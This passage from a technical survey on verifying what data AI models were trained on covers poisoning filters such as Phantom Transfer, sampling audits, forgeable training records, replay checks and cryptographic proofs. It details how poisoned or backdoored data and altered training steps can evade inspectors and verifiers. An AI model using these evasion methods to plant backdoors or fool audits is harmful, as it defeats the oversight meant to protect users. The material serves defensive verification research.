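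Some specialised filters do much better in tests on known attacks. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter based on how each example would change the model during fine-tuning, caught every poisoned example in its tests. Another filter caught most of them but raised many false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pairs of images and text, caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs across 19 poisoned datasets, with 5.4% false alarms. The most sensitive of the other filters in the same tests caught 46.9%, with 23.0% false alarms.

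*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI judges, which can read for meaning, can still miss nearly all poisoned examples. The poisoned examples in the paper are short, ordinary answers that give a model a hidden preference for a subject such as the United Kingdom. In the *basic* setting, an AI judge looked for suspicious themes without knowing about the attack. It flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. In the *oracle* setting, the judge received a full description of the attack, including the subject and some examples, and still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A filter that compared word frequencies caught 4.1% to 5.1% in the basic setting and hardly more in the oracle setting, and it wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean data.

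Removing the examples flagged by the oracle judge made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the filtered data, still named the planted subject as its favourite in 22% to 66% of answers, depending on the subject, whereas models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Inspector | Poison | Recognised | False alarms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceGuard* | 19 image-and-text datasets | 98.4% | 5.4% | 18 |
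| Most sensitive rival in the same tests | Same datasets | 46.9% | 23.0% | 2 |
| Basic AI judge (Draganov and colleagues) | Older backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word | 100% | 6.0% | 17 |
| Basic AI judge (Draganov and colleagues) | Phantom Transfer | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | At most 0.15 |
| Basic word-frequency filter (Draganov and colleagues) | Phantom Transfer | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Code-selection pipeline (Zhang and colleagues) | Poison Fountain code | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
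| High-perplexity filter (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | Three fine-tuning datasets | 0–2.8% | 5% | At most 0.6 |

Phantom Transfer builds on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. According to Draganov and colleagues' summary of that work, a model can pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. For example, a model trained on strings of numbers written by another model can acquire that model's preference for owls. A reviewer would find nothing objectionable in those strings, however carefully they read them. Subliminal learning almost disappears when the two models come from different families. Phantom Transfer does not have this limit, and it worked in nearly all the combinations of models and subjects that Draganov and colleagues tried.

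The sampling formula does not fit this kind of poison well, because no single document is recognisably bad. The poison's strength also depends on the proportion of examples that are poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The attacker therefore has to control much of a fine-tuning set, and any random sample will contain many poisoned examples that the inspector does not recognise.

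A verifier may do better by comparing whole datasets. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, one for each subject. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is nearly useless for judging a single example, but over 2,000 examples a gap of ten percentage points is about 11 times the typical chance variation. In principle, the verifier could recognise that a dataset is poisoned without identifying which documents are poisoned. But this classifier was trained on samples of the actual poison, which a real verifier would not have.

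### Planted tests and repeated reviews

A verifier can measure the inspector's sensitivity by slipping known bad documents into the sample the inspector reads, without adding them to the training corpus. If the inspector finds all of 60 planted documents, its sensitivity to documents of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁶⁰ is a little under 5%.

An inspector's measured sensitivity holds only for the kind of document used to test it. Draganov and colleagues' basic judge recognised every example of the older trigger-word backdoor but only about 1% of those from Phantom Transfer. Suppose a verifier tests an inspector with obvious backdoors, measures a sensitivity near 100%, and has it read a random 1.2% of a corpus. The verifier will calculate about a 5% chance of missing all of 250 backdoor documents. If the inspector recognises those documents only 1% of the time, the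 true chance is 97%. Testing with many kinds of planted document helps, but an attacker can still choose a kind the verifier did not think of.

Average sensitivity across attack types can also mislead. Suppose an inspector always recognises half of all attack types and never recognises the other half. Its average sensitivity is 50%, so the formula gives a 5% chance of missing all 250 malicious documents after reading 2.4% of the corpus. But all 250 probably come from one attacker and belong to one type. If the inspector has a 50% chance of being able to recognise that type, the true probability of missing them all is about 50%, and reading more documents will not lower it.

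Repeated reviews run into the same problem. Three independent reviews, each with a sensitivity of 50%, would together catch 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of poisoned documents. But if all three reviewers overlook the same half, they catch only 50% between them. More generally, let sᵢ be the chance that a single review catches document i. After r reviews, the average chance of missing a document is

average of (1 − sᵢ)ʳ ≥ (1 − s)ʳ

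where s is the average of the sᵢ. The two sides are equal only when every document is equally easy to recognise. Treating repeated reviews as independent therefore always makes them look at least as good as they are.

For Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues had an AI judge read each poisoned example three times before they tested any defence, and they discarded every example that it flagged as even slightly suspicious in any reading. The judge in the later tests was the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, and its sensitivity was low partly because the examples it had flagged had already been removed. Real attackers can also screen their examples with any publicly available filter or model. A private inspector, or one built on a different model, may miss different examples, but these tests do not show how much it would improve detection. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing suspicious in the examples,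 but did not formally test whether human reviewers would.

### Choosing which documents to read

Uniform sampling treats every document alike, so its guarantee doesn't depend on where the attacker hides the poison. A verifier who knows how poison is likely to arrive can concentrate on the riskiest sources. If it reads a fraction fⱼ of group j, which contains kⱼ bad documents, the miss probability becomes the product

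(1 − s·f₁)^k₁ × (1 − s·f₂)^k₂ × …

Suppose the attacker can only post comments, and 3.4% of a billion documents, or 34 million, come from pages with comment sections. If 250 of these are poisoned, a perfect inspector who reads a random 1.2% of the 34 million, or about 400,000, has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Sampling uniformly from all billion documents would require reading 12 million for the same chance. But if the attacker buys expired domains instead, the 400,000 documents from pages with comment sections will probably contain no poison.

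Uniform sampling is the best choice against an attacker who knows the sampling weights and can place documents anywhere with equal ease, because that attacker would use whichever group the verifier samples least. A reasonable compromise is to combine uniform sampling with extra sampling of the groups most at risk. If the verifier spreads six million draws evenly over the billion documents and uses another six million on the pages with comments, the chance of missing all 250 planted documents is about 22% at worst and practically zero if they arrived as comments.

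The verifier also has to decide what counts as one document. Anthropic points out that an attacker who controls a single web page can make it longer. All the poison may then be in one document, which a 1.2% sample misses 98.8% of the time. Cutting the corpus into passages of equal length and sampling those is safer. If the training program repeats some sources, as it did for Comma, the verifier should sample their passages in proportion to how often they are repeated.

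Another option is to screen the whole corpus with a filter that takes little compute and have a more accurate inspector read a random sample of the flagged documents. The benefit depends on the ratio of the filter's sensitivity to its false-alarm rate. If a filter for web text matched TraceGuard's rates, it would flag about 54 million of a billion documents, including 246 of the 250 poisoned ones. A perfect inspector would then need to read about 650,000 flagged documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, 18 times fewer than without the filter. With the code-selection pipeline, the inspector would read only about a fifth fewer documents. With the basic judge and Phantom Transfer, the inspector would have to read more documents than without screening, because poison is rarer among the flagged documents than in the rest. The verifier should therefore always sample some unflagged documents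 too.

Once the root is published, the random numbers for the draw can come from the verifier or from a public source. A public source is better because it lets outsiders recompute which documents the inspector should have read. A careless or bribed inspector then can't substitute easier ones without being detected. It also prevents the verifier from picking out the developer's most valuable documents.

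The parties should also agree on the number of draws in advance and publish every result, so that the developer can't repeat the audit until it passes.

### What reading costs

For a rough comparison, assume that the average document has 1,000 tokens, that a person reads 300 tokens a minute, and that an hour of their time costs $30. Reading 3,000 documents then takes 167 hours and costs $5,000. Reading 12 million takes about 670,000 hours, or more than 330 working years, and costs $20 million.

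An AI model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read one token. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore need about 1.6 × 10²² operations to read all one billion documents, or a trillion tokens. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 11,000 hours. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $22,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of having people read 1.2% of the corpus.

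If the model reads every document and its errors on different documents are independent, it needs a sensitivity of only 1.2% to match a perfect human reader who checks a 1.2% sample. Either would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 250 poisoned documents. But the model's true alarms are useful only if someone can tell them from the false ones. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 50 million clean documents, and having people check them all would cost about $83 million. With TraceGuard's rates, having people check a sample of 650,000 flagged documents would cost about $1.1 million.

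Inspectors who read documents will find poison only if they can recognise it, and removing poison is harder than detecting it. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. But an attacker who expects this can plant 625 and still have 250 left. If the filter caught 98.4%, the attacker would need to plant about 15,600. Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that planting that many through comments would take attempts on nearly 12 million web pages.

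## Replaying parts of the training run

Even if a committed corpus passes inspection, a dishonest developer may have trained the model on something else. A full replay would expose this but takes about as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to replay only a small part. Most of their schemes follow the same procedure:

1. During training, the developer keeps a record of the data order, the random seeds, the settings and the weights at regular intervals.
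2. The developer commits to this record, for example by publishing a Merkle root of the saved weights.
3. The verifier picks parts of the run at random, and the developer opens the record for those parts.
4. The verifier loads the saved weights, reruns the steps on the committed data and compares the result with the next saved weights.

As with sampled documents, the verifier has to choose which parts to replay after the developer has made its commitment. Otherwise, the developer could train honestly only in the parts the verifier will check. The record must also cover anything that happens after the last training step. For example, each Comma model is an average of ten checkpoints, so a verifier would have to recompute the average too.

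### The chance of missing an altered step

Call a step *altered* if its recorded result does not follow from the recorded starting weights, the declared data and the declared settings. Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a replay always exposes an altered step. One altered step then escapes with probability 1 − p, and k altered steps all escape with probability

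(1 − p)ᵏ

This is Berghoff's spot-check formula again, with a fixed probability per step instead of a fixed number of draws.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 50 altered steps | 250 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

If 299 steps were altered, replaying 1% of all steps leaves a 5% chance of missing every altered one, and the chance is smaller if more were altered. For a run like Comma v0.1-1T, that means replaying about 4,780 of 478,000 steps, which would take roughly 290 chip-hours instead of 29,000 for the full run. This is a strong check against a developer who mixes undeclared text into the whole run, since that alters thousands of steps.

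Replaying a random sample of steps is a weak check against concentrated tampering, because an alteration is visible only at the step where it happens. If a developer slips undeclared text into step 1,000, the later steps start from the resulting weights and follow the rules, so replaying them reveals nothing wrong. Each Comma batch held about 2.1 million tokens, and 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens would fill only about an eighth of one. If 1% of steps are replayed, the documents escape detection 8% of the time when spread over 250 steps and 99% of the time when placed in a single batch. Souly and colleagues placed their 250 documents at random positions, so their experiments do not show whether putting them all in one batch would work as well.

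A dishonest developer could also, more crudely, train another model in secret and swap in its weights at one step of the recorded run. Random replay at 1% would miss this 99% of the time too. But such a swap usually changes the weights much more than an ordinary step does, so a verifier who can see the saved weights can always replay the steps with the largest changes and pick the rest at random. The developer could split the swap into many small changes, but random replay would probably catch at least one of them. A small but harmful edit at a single step can still escape both checks.

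Storage limits make concentrated tampering easier to hide. To resume training with the common optimizer AdamW, a verifier needs three numbers per weight. At four bytes each, that is 84 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. Saving every step of a run as long as Comma's would take 40 petabytes. Saving every 1,000 steps takes 40 terabytes, but the verifier then has to replay whole 1,000-step segments, and k counts altered segments. A developer who tampers with 250 consecutive steps alters only one or two segments.

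### Records that anyone could forge

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of check for deep learning in *Proof-of-Learning*. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, reasoning that only the party who trained it could produce a convincing record of its training. Their record holds the weights at regular intervals, a list of the examples in each batch, signatures of those examples, and the settings. The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look like fresh random draws. This test is quite sensitive to ordinary training, and for one image model a single update was enough on average to fail it. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a valid record of its own, and so on back to a random start.

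To save work, the verifier in this scheme replays only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, rather than a random sample. This assumed that a forged record would contain suspicious jumps. But Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included most of the original researchers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger can control which updates the verifier checks, for example by including a few large, genuine updates and faking the rest.

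Another forgery exploits the error margin that the verifier allows for hardware noise. The forger takes a finished model and places many checkpoints on a straight line from some starting point to the model's weights, spaced more closely than the margin. The forger then invents training data that barely move the weights. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights stay almost where they were, so the next checkpoint lies within the margin and the record passes. Fang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack fails if the verifier requires short segments, but they also built forgeries that take less computation and work across different settings. They concluded that proving this kind of check secure requires a better understanding of how noise affects training.

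Forged training records are a problem for claims about what data a model was trained on, as well as claims about who owns it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery makes it appear that a model was both trained and not trained on the same examples. A developer could use one to make it look as if a model was never trained on a pirated book. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes forgers who choose the data first and then compute the weights from those who make up the weights first and then find data to fit them. Committing to the dataset before training blocks the second method, unless the forger can get the same effect by rearranging real data.

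### Fixing the order and testing the model's memory

Choi and colleagues prevent such rearrangement by taking the choice of order away from the developer. Their scheme, *Proof-of-Training-Data*, derives the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document produces a completely different run. A forger can no longer tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document, because those weights depend on the document. The number r lets honest developers repeat an experiment, but it also gives dishonest ones about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Replacing r with a public random number announced after the commitment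 would remove that choice.

The scheme also includes a test that needs no retraining. Language models briefly remember what they have just read. Choi and colleagues measure this with the *loss*, a number that is high when a model predicts a text badly:

M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out texts − loss of W on d

If document d was in the segment that led to checkpoint W, M should jump at that checkpoint and then fade. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the average jump was largest where the record and the checkpoints matched. Testing 1% of the documents in each segment takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

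The test detected checkpoints made by interpolating linearly between two models, and records joined from two different runs. It can also put an upper bound on how much of the declared text the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out texts have a jump below some threshold, but only 4% of the sampled training texts do. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so skipping more than 40% of the segment would put more than 4% of the sample below the threshold. The developer therefore skipped at most about 40% of the segment, apart from sampling error.

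The memory test can't detect undeclared additions, because the verifier doesn't have the added documents. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more text as computer code, the test missed the addition. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the tampering. But a developer can reduce the movement by leaving out as much declared text as it adds, and a modest addition in a few segments would go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights and does not cover reinforcement learning.

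### A fingerprint for every step

*Training Witnesses*, the September 2026 paper by Liu and Sharma, removes the need to store huge checkpoints by moving the replay into the training run itself. A protected program runs next to the training program on the developer's machines. For each update, it goes through the following steps:

1. It records a short fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
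2. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and optimizer hash.
3. It hashes all of this together with secret material and uses the result to decide whether to replay the update. The probability is 1% in the main tests.
4. If it replays the update, it compares the fingerprints and the complete optimizer state, and it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash. Each signing key works for one entry only, and the program then replaces it.

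The decision in step 3 depends on the recorded result, so the developer can't find out whether the program will replay an update before deciding whether to cheat. The verifier receives the resulting chain as a certificate and can check it on a single processor core without rerunning any training.

The fingerprint multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with only a few columns and hashes the result. To see how this works, take a row of two weights, 1 and 2, and a single column with the entries 0.6 and 0.8. The fingerprint is

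0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

Changing either weight alone changes the result. To keep it at 2.2, an attacker has to change both, for example to 1.8 and 1.4. In general, if the random matrix has l columns, an attacker has to change at least l + 1 weights within a row to leave the fingerprint unchanged. Comparing a randomly chosen weight is therefore more likely to find a hidden edit.

The certificate also contains a hash of every passage of a fixed length in the declared data. A publisher can use these hashes to look for a verbatim chapter of a novel, even if the rest of the book is not in the data. Simple absence proofs from a Merkle tree would miss a chapter included on its own. The hashes still would not detect a translation or a thorough rewrite.

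On a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Most of the extra time goes into copying the optimizer state and writing the record, which would still be necessary if fewer steps were replayed. With the same overhead, a run the size of Comma's would need about 5,500 additional chip-hours.

Liu and Sharma then tampered with the data by replacing, adding or removing sequences. With 1% of updates replayed, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to count as effective poisoning in earlier research, and detection rates matched their predictions almost exactly. In the same comparison, the memory test from *Proof-of-Training-Data* did not reliably detect added text. However, they spread their attacks evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random replay, and an attack that altered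 only one step would still escape detection 99% of the time.

### The worst case on paper

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It has to cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, leaves the optimizer state alone and chooses the edit so that the fingerprint stays the same. The protected program catches this only if it replays the step and the one weight it compares happens to be among those edited. For a single altered step, the bound on the miss probability is

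1 − p (l + 1) / |Θ|

where |Θ| is the number of weights in the model. Suppose a fingerprint has 20 columns. With p = 1% and 2.02 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching one altered step is then about 1 in 10 billion. For 250 altered steps it is about 1 in 38 million, and the attacker would have to alter some 29 billion steps before the bound on the miss probability fell to 5%. Fingerprints with 2,000 columns would reduce that to 300 million steps, still far more than any training run contains.

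Undeclared text is easier to catch than a direct edit made during a step. With an optimizer such as AdamW, training on a different batch changes the optimizer state, which the program compares in full. The chance of escaping detection is then at most 99% for one altered step and 0.99ᵏ for k steps, as in the simple formula. The near-empty guarantee applies only to direct edits made during a step. Edits to the released model after training can also be detected, because the certificate contains an ordinary hash of the model.

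For direct edits, a verifier has to rely on experiments. Liu and Sharma searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its answers to chosen texts but leave the fingerprint the same. Rounding errors revealed all the attempts they report. In a related test, the edits that escaped detection barely affected the model's output. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few kinds of attack on a small model.

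The system also depends on several assumptions:

- **The protected program stays intact.** The developer controls the machine it runs on, so the program hides its keys inside scrambled code. If the developer extracts the keys, it can sign anything. An AI coding agent tried to forge a certificate for eight hours and failed, but nobody has done a full professional security audit. The formal proof assumes a cryptographic proof of the program's execution instead, which would be safer and much slower.
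- **The verifier knows the starting weights.** Otherwise, a developer could train on undeclared text first and present the result as the starting point.
- **The training program is small.** A program that contained a pirated library could train on it without ever listing it as data, so the system measures the program's size.
- **Every attempt counts.** The verifier has to register each run and treat an abandoned one as a failure.

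The last assumption matters more than Liu and Sharma suggest. They estimate that, with a 1% check, a cheating developer would need about 100 full runs to get a clean certificate. But by their bound, a run with 250 altered steps could pass 8% of the time, so about 12 attempts would be enough. The developer could also stop each failed attempt as soon as a replay detected an altered step.

### Why honest replays disagree

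The protected program replays steps on the same hardware that trained the model, so the results should be identical. A verifier with different chips can't expect an exact match, because computers round numbers after each operation and the order of a sum therefore affects the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split it differently.

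These tiny differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image model from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. The distance between the retrained model and the original was 96% of the distance between models trained independently from different starting weights. Over a single step, the largest gap was only about 0.1% of that distance, which is why verifiers compare short segments. Switching to deterministic operations reduced the final gap to 57% for this model, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It didn't help for a larger model. More recent software can repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU, but results still differ between types.

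The verifier therefore has to accept any result within some margin of the recorded one. A narrower margin excludes more tampering but risks rejecting honest developers. If replaying an altered step detects the change with probability r, the probability of missing the tampering becomes (1 − p·r)ᵏ. For changes that always stay inside the margin, r is zero, so replaying more steps doesn't help.

### What fits inside the margin

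Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured in *OVIG* how much an attacker can do within the margin. They picked 100 test inputs that a model only just got right and, during 100 training steps, nudged each update towards the runner-up answer as strongly as the check allowed. Without any check, 86% of the chosen answers flipped for Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Using only a version of the memory test did not change this rate. The table shows the results when the verifier compared weights by their overall distance, with a margin based on honest replays.

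| Steps between comparisons | Qwen3-4B answers flipped | BERT-large answers flipped | ResNet-152 answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Testing the finished models would probably not have revealed the attack. In a longer run, the attack flipped all ten targeted answers from the image model ResNet, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

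OVIG, the system Su and colleagues propose, compares gradients instead. A gradient lists how training would next adjust each weight. The verifier replays a segment, then computes the gradient on the same batch at its own endpoint and at the developer's. It checks the median difference between the two gradients, the largest difference and many percentiles in between, so that averaging can't hide a big change to a few weights. The limits are three times the differences that appear when the same training is run honestly on several types of GPU. Under this check, none of the chosen answers flipped, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons.

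Honest work rarely fails the wider limits. In most tests, at most 0.1% of honest segments failed. The rate was 1.1% when the limits were set on a dataset of mathematics problems but the training used general instructions. At that rate, a verifier who checks 25 segments and rejects the run if any fails would reject about 24% of honest developers. Setting the limits on the same kind of data as the training uses avoids most of these false rejections.

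In Su and colleagues' recommended set-up, a committee of five verifiers replays 5% of the segments, which adds 14.3% to the training computation. They estimate this for a million steps of fine-tuning that changes only 25 million of the model's weights. Comparing every 2,000 steps reduces the stored evidence from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. But the perfect detection rate applies only to segments the committee replays. A developer who tampers with a single segment, which could be 2,000 consecutive steps, still goes undetected 95% of the time.

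OVIG addresses this by requiring the developer to pay a deposit, which is lost if the committee finds tampering. A large enough deposit makes cheating unprofitable on average. For ordinary shortcuts, such as skipping data to save computing time, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $490. But by their formula, someone who expects to gain $1 million from a backdoor in one segment would have to deposit about $21 million, assuming a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly punishing an honest developer. A government or a criminal group may not respond to such incentives at all. The scheme also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not cover attacks on the optimizer state.

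### The price of exact agreement

A margin is unnecessary if two different GPUs can be made to produce identical weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieve this by computing with more digits than the final model needs and rounding after every layer. Rounding usually removes the small differences between GPUs, but it can fail when a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way its GPU rounded in close cases, and the verifier copies that choice.

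With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The size of the logs is a bigger obstacle than the slowdown. GPT-2 needed 18 megabytes of logs per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. If the logs grew in proportion to the text, a run on a trillion tokens would produce 35 petabytes of logs even for this tiny model, compared with about four terabytes of text. The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the logged data was unnecessary. If the developer could predict which values would need correcting, it could shrink the logs to almost nothing.

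The scheme is called *optimistic* because everyone accepts the developer's result unless someone challenges it. An independent auditor who challenges the result repeats the whole run. Both sides build a Merkle tree over their checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree, following the branch where the hashes disagree, until they find the first checkpoint on which they differ. For a run of 478,000 steps with a checkpoint at each, this takes about 19 comparisons. A judge then reruns only the step that produced that checkpoint to see who is right, which also protects an honest developer against a false accusation.

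One honest auditor who repeats the run is enough to detect even a single altered step. The developer could still lie about close rounding decisions and pick the version of the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives it too little freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

| Check | Share replayed | Chance of missing one altered step or segment | Extra computation | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
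|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test (Choi and colleagues) | None | Does not detect added text | 1.3% | No outside party |
| Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 1% of steps | 99% or more | Up to 19% | The protected program |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 5% of segments | 95% | 14% | Most of the committee |
| Independent re-training (Srivastava and colleagues) | Everything | Practically 0 | 20–40% for the developer and 130–170% for the auditor | One honest auditor |

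For a run the size of Comma's, the auditor's share would be about 38,000 to 49,000 chip-hours. A court case over a large pirated library might justify that expense, but a routine audit would not. Rounding logs also work with partial replay. The verifier then replays only 1% of the run and needs no margin, but the chance of missing a single altered step goes back up to 99%.

Secrecy is often a bigger obstacle than cost. The memory test, OVIG and independent re-training all require the developer to show someone else its training data and weights, which few companies would do for a competitor or a foreign government. Witnesses lets the developer keep the training data private, but the verifier still needs the starting and final weights and has to trust a program on the developer's own machine. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let the verifier check the training without seeing the data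 or weights, and without trusting such a program.

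## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check training without rerunning any of it or seeing the data and weights. The developer does extra computation to produce the proof, a short file that the verifier can often check in under a second. A developer has practically no chance of producing a file that passes the check if the claim about training is false.

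### How a short proof can cover a long computation

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a developer presents two matrices A and B and claims that their product is C (semicolons separate the rows):

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51)

The last entry of C should be 50. A verifier can discover this without multiplying A by B, using a test named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. It picks a random column of numbers r, say (3, 7), and checks whether A·(B·r) equals C·r:

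B·r = (5×3 + 6×7, 7×3 + 8×7) = (57, 77)

A·(B·r) = (1×57 + 2×77, 3×57 + 4×77) = (211, 479)

C·r = (19×3 + 22×7, 43×3 + 51×7) = (211, 486)

The results differ, so C is wrong. The check would have missed the error only if the second number in r had been 0, which happens one time in ten if the verifier picks random digits. In general, if the verifier picks each number in r at random from q possibilities, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q.

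Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while checking the product with Freivalds' test takes 3n². With n = 16,384, a typical size in a large language model, the test takes about 5,500 times fewer. Its result depends on every entry of the product, and the upper limit on its probability of missing an error is the same whether one entry is wrong or all of them are. A random replay, by contrast, usually misses a single altered step.

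Proofs of whole computations extend this idea:

1. The developer rewrites the computation as a long list of simple equations, called *constraints*, between whole numbers modulo a large prime.
2. It encodes all the intermediate results as one polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 2x + 1 but of enormous degree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so changing one intermediate result changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere.
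3. It commits to the polynomial, and the verifier checks the equations at a random point. With a degree of a billion and 2²⁵⁴ possible points, a false polynomial passes with probability of about 10⁹/2²⁵⁴, or 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸.
4. To avoid a conversation, the developer computes the random point by hashing its own commitment. This would be unsafe in a spot check of documents, but here each attempt to cheat succeeds with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸, so retrying is hopeless.

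The file then contains only the commitment, a few values and evidence that the values match the commitment. A developer can also prove that earlier proofs passed verification, and so condense the proofs of many steps into one. To make a proof a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer masks the opened values with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the data beyond the claim being proved.

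### What a proof of training shows

A zero-knowledge proof of training establishes a statement of this form:

*The developer knows a dataset D and a seed s such that D matches the published root and Train(D, s) gives the weights in the published commitment.*

The proof shows that these weights result from running this procedure on this committed dataset. If it covers every step, even a single altered step will be detected, except with negligible probability. This establishes that the developer trained the model on the committed dataset and no other data, as long as training started from fresh random weights and the developer could not choose a convenient seed.

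A proof of training takes the dataset as given. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes running a program correctly from feeding it correct data. Cryptography can ensure that a program fetched the New York weather from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. In the same way, the proof can be valid even if the training documents are pirated or poisoned.

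A developer can also prove facts about the training data if the question can be written as a program. Allen and colleagues describe ZKAudit, a system that works in two stages. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the weights and data, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. A publisher could submit a program that counts passages from its novel in the training data and learn only the count.

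### What proofs cost today

Proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems using the times their developers reported. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image model with 10.1 million weights. The verifier needs 130 milliseconds to check the proof. At 882 seconds per iteration, proving as many iterations as Comma's run had steps would take more than 13 years, even though VGG-11 is about 700 times smaller than Comma. ZKAudit needs 328 seconds per iteration for an image model with 3.5 million weights.

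Sun and Zhang reported in 2023 that zkDL was much faster, taking less than a second to prove each update for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. The networks and proof systems differ, so the number of weights alone is a poor predictor of proving time.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove when the developer freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. The verifier checks a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes in under 200 milliseconds. Their proof method replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

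Two other systems have very short proving times, but they leave out the training itself.

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to link a model's answers to an approved dataset, such as a hospital's records. An authority signs a description of the dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model and commits to ΔW, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The developer then derives a list of numbers v from secret values tied to the signed description, multiplies v entry by entry with ΔW, and adds up the products. The proof shows that the signature is valid and that the developer did this arithmetic correctly.

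None of that depends on how the developer obtained the new weights. If v = (3, 5), a model trained on the hospital's records might have ΔW = (2, −1), which gives 3×2 − 5×1 = 1. A model trained on something else might have ΔW = (4, 2), which gives 22. Both sums are correct, so both developers can produce a valid proof. The formal soundness definition counts a proof as forged only if the authority never signed the description, so a developer who holds a genuine signature can attach it to a model trained on other data. The equations therefore do not support Namazi and colleagues' description of the result as a statistical guarantee that the model was exposed to the claimed data.

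zkLLMPoT's full title calls it a proof of training, but it proves a model's performance. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't tune the model to the test. The time to prove this doesn't grow with the length of training, since the proof covers only one evaluation of the finished model.

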